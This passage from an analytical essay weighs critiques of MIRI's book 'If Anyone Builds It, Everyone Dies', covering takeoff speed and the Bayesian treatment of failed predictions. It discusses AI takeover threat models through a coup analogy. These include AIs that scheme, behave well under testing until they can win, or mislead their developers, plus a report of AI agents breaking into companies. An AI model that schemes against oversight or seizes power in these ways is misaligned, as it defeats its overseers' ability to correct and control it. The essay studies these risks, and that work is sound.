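He therefore rejected the question of whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. He would ask first whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can align the next one, and so on. At each step, the supervisors are only slightly weaker than the system they supervise. This approach doesn't need one discovery that works at every level, but every step has to succeed, and an AI with a hidden flaw could pass it to the next AI through its work.

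Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), found the same gap in the book's wording. He sympathized with the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with techniques like today's. But the book often drops the qualification. To get from the qualified claim to the title, a reader must assume that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or that the differences won't help. He doubted both assumptions.

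Yudkowsky's concession about the near-human range matters most here. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish says it was understandable to think the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was small, but that this turned out to be quite wrong. If AI spends years in that gap, people might be able to use agents that are not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research. Mowshowitz, who largely sides with the book, calls this period "a major source of hope", though he expects it to last years rather than decades.

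### Insufficient, not irrelevant

An early version of Collier's review said Yudkowsky thinks present AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that any current work is irrelevant. Harms replied that Yudkowsky considers the work insufficient. Harms compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would already have spacecraft and much useful knowledge, but a miss would kill everyone, however similar the mission was to earlier ones.

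"One shot" can mean that people can't recover from a failure or that they can't prepare. Harms is right that the first doesn't imply the second, as the asteroid example shows. But the first doesn't imply that they will fail either, since engineers with enough relevant experience might well deflect the asteroid. The book needs a further reason to expect failure, and Harms's reason is that the problem is too hard for a civilization that handles it as badly as ours does.

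Bensinger answered MacAskill in a similar way. He thought more time would help about as little as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He compared a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a hard one to driving off a 2,000-foot cliff, since the driver will probably die either way. He and a colleague at MIRI also expected that, if companies keep racing, "basically none" of the necessary research progress would come from humans and AIs below superhuman level. They thought slightly superhuman AIs would admit they were stumped, work against their makers, lead them confidently in the wrong direction, or visibly get nowhere.

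This disagreement is about whether AI will speed up alignment research more than other AI research. Suppose that at today's pace, it would take 15 years to get from the first useful AI assistants to superintelligence, and 30 years to solve alignment. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, superintelligence arrives in three years, when alignment is half done. If nothing speeds up, superintelligence arrives in 15 years and alignment is still half done, so the length of the takeoff makes no difference. But if AI makes alignment research ten times faster and other AI research only five times faster, alignment is solved in three years, just as superintelligence arrives.

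So a slow takeoff is not enough for MacAskill's hope, because the outcome Bensinger fears could still happen. In this example, the outcome depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Yudkowsky worries that AI will become very good at anything people can test conclusively, which includes making better AI. Nobody has a conclusive test of whether a superintelligence would be safe, so his worry supports Bensinger's view here. The example leaves out things that AI can't easily speed up, such as passing laws or negotiating treaties, and a slower takeoff helps directly with those.

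MacAskill replied that if the claim is only that the work is insufficient, its proponents have to explain why they are so confident. The work would include help from AIs of about human level, and people might gain time by controlling AIs they don't trust or by making deals with them. He still saw no case that only a worldwide moratorium would make a meaningful difference. Another participant asked why anybody should be confident that such work would be enough. That doubt is a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't support the prediction that everyone will die, because someone who is unsure whether the work would be enough shouldn't predict that it will fail.

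Bensinger also misread MacAskill as more or less wanting governments to sit back while companies raced. MacAskill replied that this wasn't his view at all and that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition. His best guess was that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one, though he gave a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. So he too expected quite rapid progress, and disagreed with MIRI mainly about how much people could do during it.

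### The general and his soldiers

Bensinger's main argument that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger is an analogy to a coup. A general who gets only one new soldier a day will still, on some day, have an army large enough to seize power. Every test before that day shows how the general behaves when a coup would fail, so a loyal general and a patient, ambitious one might both pass every test.

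The story doesn't depend on any jump in ability. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point about AI. People can safely test only an AI that sees no realistic way to kill everyone, but the AI that has to be safe will see one. Harms adds that an AI too weak to take over might not think about it, because doing so wouldn't get it anything it wants. The first dangerous AI could then also be the first to put serious effort into scheming, although he says it could equally be much like earlier models.

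Whoever employs a general could still learn something in advance about whether he would attempt a coup. One of several ways is to make him believe that a coup would succeed and see whether he attempts it. Developers can set similar traps for AIs, and they learn a great deal if a model falls for one. But as AIs get better at recognizing traps, passing the test becomes weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

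Another way is to read the general's mind. Bensinger doubts that anybody will be able to do this reliably with AIs if companies race ahead, but he considers what would follow if they could. Suppose the general keeps wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, and his employer trains him until he stops. The training worked while he was too weak to win, but it also has to work once he is strong enough, and by then an AI and its opportunities will both have changed. This is a serious difficulty, though reading the general's thoughts would also have given the employer a reason to stop sending soldiers.

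Finally, generals sometimes try too early. Suppose five attempts have a 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 66%. The first attempt will almost certainly fail and give a warning, but if nobody acts on the warnings, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The AI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 were like impatient generals, because people discovered them while they could still be stopped. That weakens the assumption that dangerous AIs will behave perfectly until they can win, but it doesn't show that a more capable AI would be equally impatient.

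### Whether there is one crossing

The story also assumes that a fixed number of soldiers is enough for a coup. Collier objected that no level of intelligence is enough by itself for an AI to take over the world, because success also depends on who opposes it and what they do. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't overthrow humanity. Biologists had told her, for example, that the biological engineering in takeover stories would take many slow real-world experiments, however clever the designer was. The palace guard in the story may also grow, and if it gains two soldiers a day while the general gains one, the general will never have enough for a coup.

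It is uncertain whether the guard will keep up, because the best guards against a powerful AI would probably be other powerful AIs. A supporter of the book compared this to chess, where teams of a human and a computer were once the strongest players but now make more mistakes than computers alone. The supporter thought human control at the top of any chain of AIs would eventually disappear in the same way. However, a country has a reason to keep humans in charge even if they are weaker than the AIs, unlike a chess tournament, and its laws can require it.

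A commenter in the same discussion denied that there would be a decisive AI. They compared AI to genetically engineered people who become a little smarter and healthier with each generation. Such people might eventually hold most positions of power and most of the wealth, but nobody could point to the moment when somebody created "the superhuman". In the same way, companies could release imperfect AIs, watch them fail and correct the next version, so no single release would need to be perfect.

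One reply was that the book's argument is about the first failure that people can't contain, however capable the AI is when it happens. Anyone who expects that every failure can be contained rejects this premise, which is a coherent position but needs its own defense. Another reader worried that people might pass the point of no return without noticing, long before AIs took over. As an example, the reader cited an argument from the same page that a ban on AI development would now be too costly because so much of the stock market depends on AI. Hardly anyone could have made that argument five years earlier.

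A gradual transfer of power therefore gives people more chances to correct mistakes, but each transfer can also make the next correction harder. Mowshowitz falls between the two sides. He thinks that even the progress people call slow is so fast that they effectively get one shot, and that they are ignoring the many clear warnings that come before it. If he is right, whether anybody responds to the warnings matters more than whether progress is continuous.

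The case for catastrophe thus requires that some AI, or group of AIs, become able to take power irreversibly, that its goals lead it to do so, and that people not have learned enough by then to prevent it. A fast takeoff makes the last condition much more likely, but an extremely difficult problem or negligence could have the same effect. Collier is right that if the book gave up fast takeoff, it could remain equally certain only by relying more on the problem's difficulty. MacAskill and Shlegeris find the book's confidence about that difficulty unsupported.

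### The charge that MIRI does not update

Collier complains more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2008, she writes, Yudkowsky imagined AI that was designed and trained completely differently from today's, but the core of MIRI's story has stayed the same. She points out that their book answers five reasons why an AI might spare people, and all five answers were already available in 2008. MacAskill was also disappointed not to find meaningful updates from recent progress in machine learning. Barnett and colleagues make the charge in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

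Collier's best example is the book's emphasis on developers growing AIs rather than crafting them. The book treats this as a reason to expect alien goals. But in 2006, according to Collier, Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion while assuming that programmers would craft AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. Harms doesn't remember that ever being the main argument. He remembers MIRI arguing that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them.

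MIRI's reasons for expecting catastrophe did change. Bensinger quoted a recent private comment in which Yudkowsky explained why the book says little about his old thesis that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky used to worry about an AI that cared about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He now thinks the technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values come that close to ours, and expects goals that look roughly right in training but lead to very different results outside it. Bensinger considered the situation much more dire than in 2010.

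This history doesn't show that MIRI reasoned badly, because a person can find new and better reasons for an old conclusion. MIRI's reasoning would be suspect if it treated every possible development as bad news. If grown AIs are more dangerous than crafted ones, then a discovery that AI would be crafted should have counted as good news. Yudkowsky passes this test fairly well, because in 2008 he was already objecting to neural networks because nobody understood how they worked. He also called the central role of language models a small update in favor of success. He has a harder time passing it on takeoff, where slower progress than he expected seems to have made him no more hopeful.

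### Dividing the blame for a failed prediction

Philosophers have studied this situation for more than a century. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. They can use probability theory to judge which is more likely to be false.

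Suppose a core claim, H, and a side claim, A, together imply that some event is very unlikely, and then the event happens. Before the event, H had a probability of 0.8 and A had a probability of 0.7, and the two were independent. The third column of the table gives illustrative chances of the event in each case.

| True claims | Probability before | Chance of the event | Product | Probability after |
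|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| H only | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.51 |
| A only | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.13 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.234, gives the last column. The core claim, H, is true in the first two rows, so its probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.63. The side claim, A, is true in the first and third rows, so its probability falls further, from 0.70 to about 0.36.

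The philosopher Jon Dorling used this method in 1979 to defend scientists who keep a theory after a failed prediction. In the 1850s astronomers learned that Newton's theory explained only about half of a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion. Dorling assigned a prior probability of 0.9 to Newton's theory and 0.6 to the assumption that tides had no noticeable effect on the motion. By his figures, the failed prediction reduced the probability of the assumption about tides to below 0.01. The probability of Newton's theory barely fell, because no serious rival made the observed acceleration likely either.

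Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), isolated the effect of learning simply that H and A are not both true. If they were independent, the new probability of H is

P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A)).

With the numbers above, the probability of H falls to about 0.55. If the probability of A had started at 0.9 instead of 0.7, H would have fallen to about 0.29. So the more confident people were in a side claim, the less justified they are in blaming it afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who was once very confident of a fast takeoff.

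But MIRI has a good reply. Let H be the claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic, and A the claim that takeoff will be fast. If A is true, AI is unlikely to spend years near human level, whether or not H is true. The chance of this happening in the "A only" row should therefore be 0.05, the same as in the first row. With that change, the probability of A falls to about 0.19 and the probability of H stays at exactly 0.80. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky could admit his mistake about the near-human range without becoming less confident in H.

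But the calculation still assumes that H and A are independent, which Collier and MacAskill deny. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe (H) a probability of 0.90 if takeoff is fast (A) and 0.57 if it is slow. With A at 0.70, H again starts at about 0.80. When A falls to 0.19, H falls to about 0.63, although the evidence bears directly only on A. So the charge that MIRI doesn't update depends on the earlier dispute over whether a slow takeoff is just as deadly as a fast one. If it is, MIRI had no reason to change its estimate of the catastrophe, and if it is somewhat less deadly, MIRI should have become somewhat more hopeful.

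Judging by its own replies, MIRI should be at least a little more hopeful. Harms says that a long, slow period of adaptation would help, and Bensinger grants that going slower makes success slightly more likely. MacAskill describes a group of researchers, including Christiano and Shlegeris, who take the risk of an AI takeover very seriously but, by his account, put it at roughly 1% to 40%. Most of them expect a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does. Their views show that someone can fear AI without expecting a fast takeoff, but such people tend to be much less certain of disaster. It is legitimate to blame the side claim, but confidence in H should usually fall too. Here the drop should be small only for someone who already had strong separate reasons to think alignment nearly hopeless.

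### How essential fast takeoff was before 2020

MIRI's older texts are mixed on whether its argument would fail without a fast takeoff. If they had always said it would, MIRI's present position would look like a retreat. Collier could cite *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at Yudkowsky's institute. The paper describes the danger this way: "an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value". Harms also acknowledges MIRI's early work on how an AI could keep its goals while building improved versions of itself. That work would matter most if AI improved mainly that way.

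Soares's *Four Background Claims* (2015) lists the assumptions behind MIRI's work: humans have a general ability to solve problems, AI could become much more intelligent than humans, highly intelligent AI would shape the future, and it wouldn't be beneficial by default. None of the four is about how quickly this would happen. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had told Hanson that his own core argument would hold even if FOOM took two years, though two years is still short.

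In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that possible sharp jumps in intelligence set a higher standard for safety, because programmers couldn't count on monitoring an AI or rewriting it against its will. But he immediately added that nobody should rely on that anyway, since "[t]he indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt you". He gave three reasons for assuming large jumps, of which only the last was a forecast: it was the cautious assumption, it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. He also wrote that wherever slow improvement was the more cautious assumption, he would demand a plan that still worked if AI "lingers at a near-human stage for years or longer".
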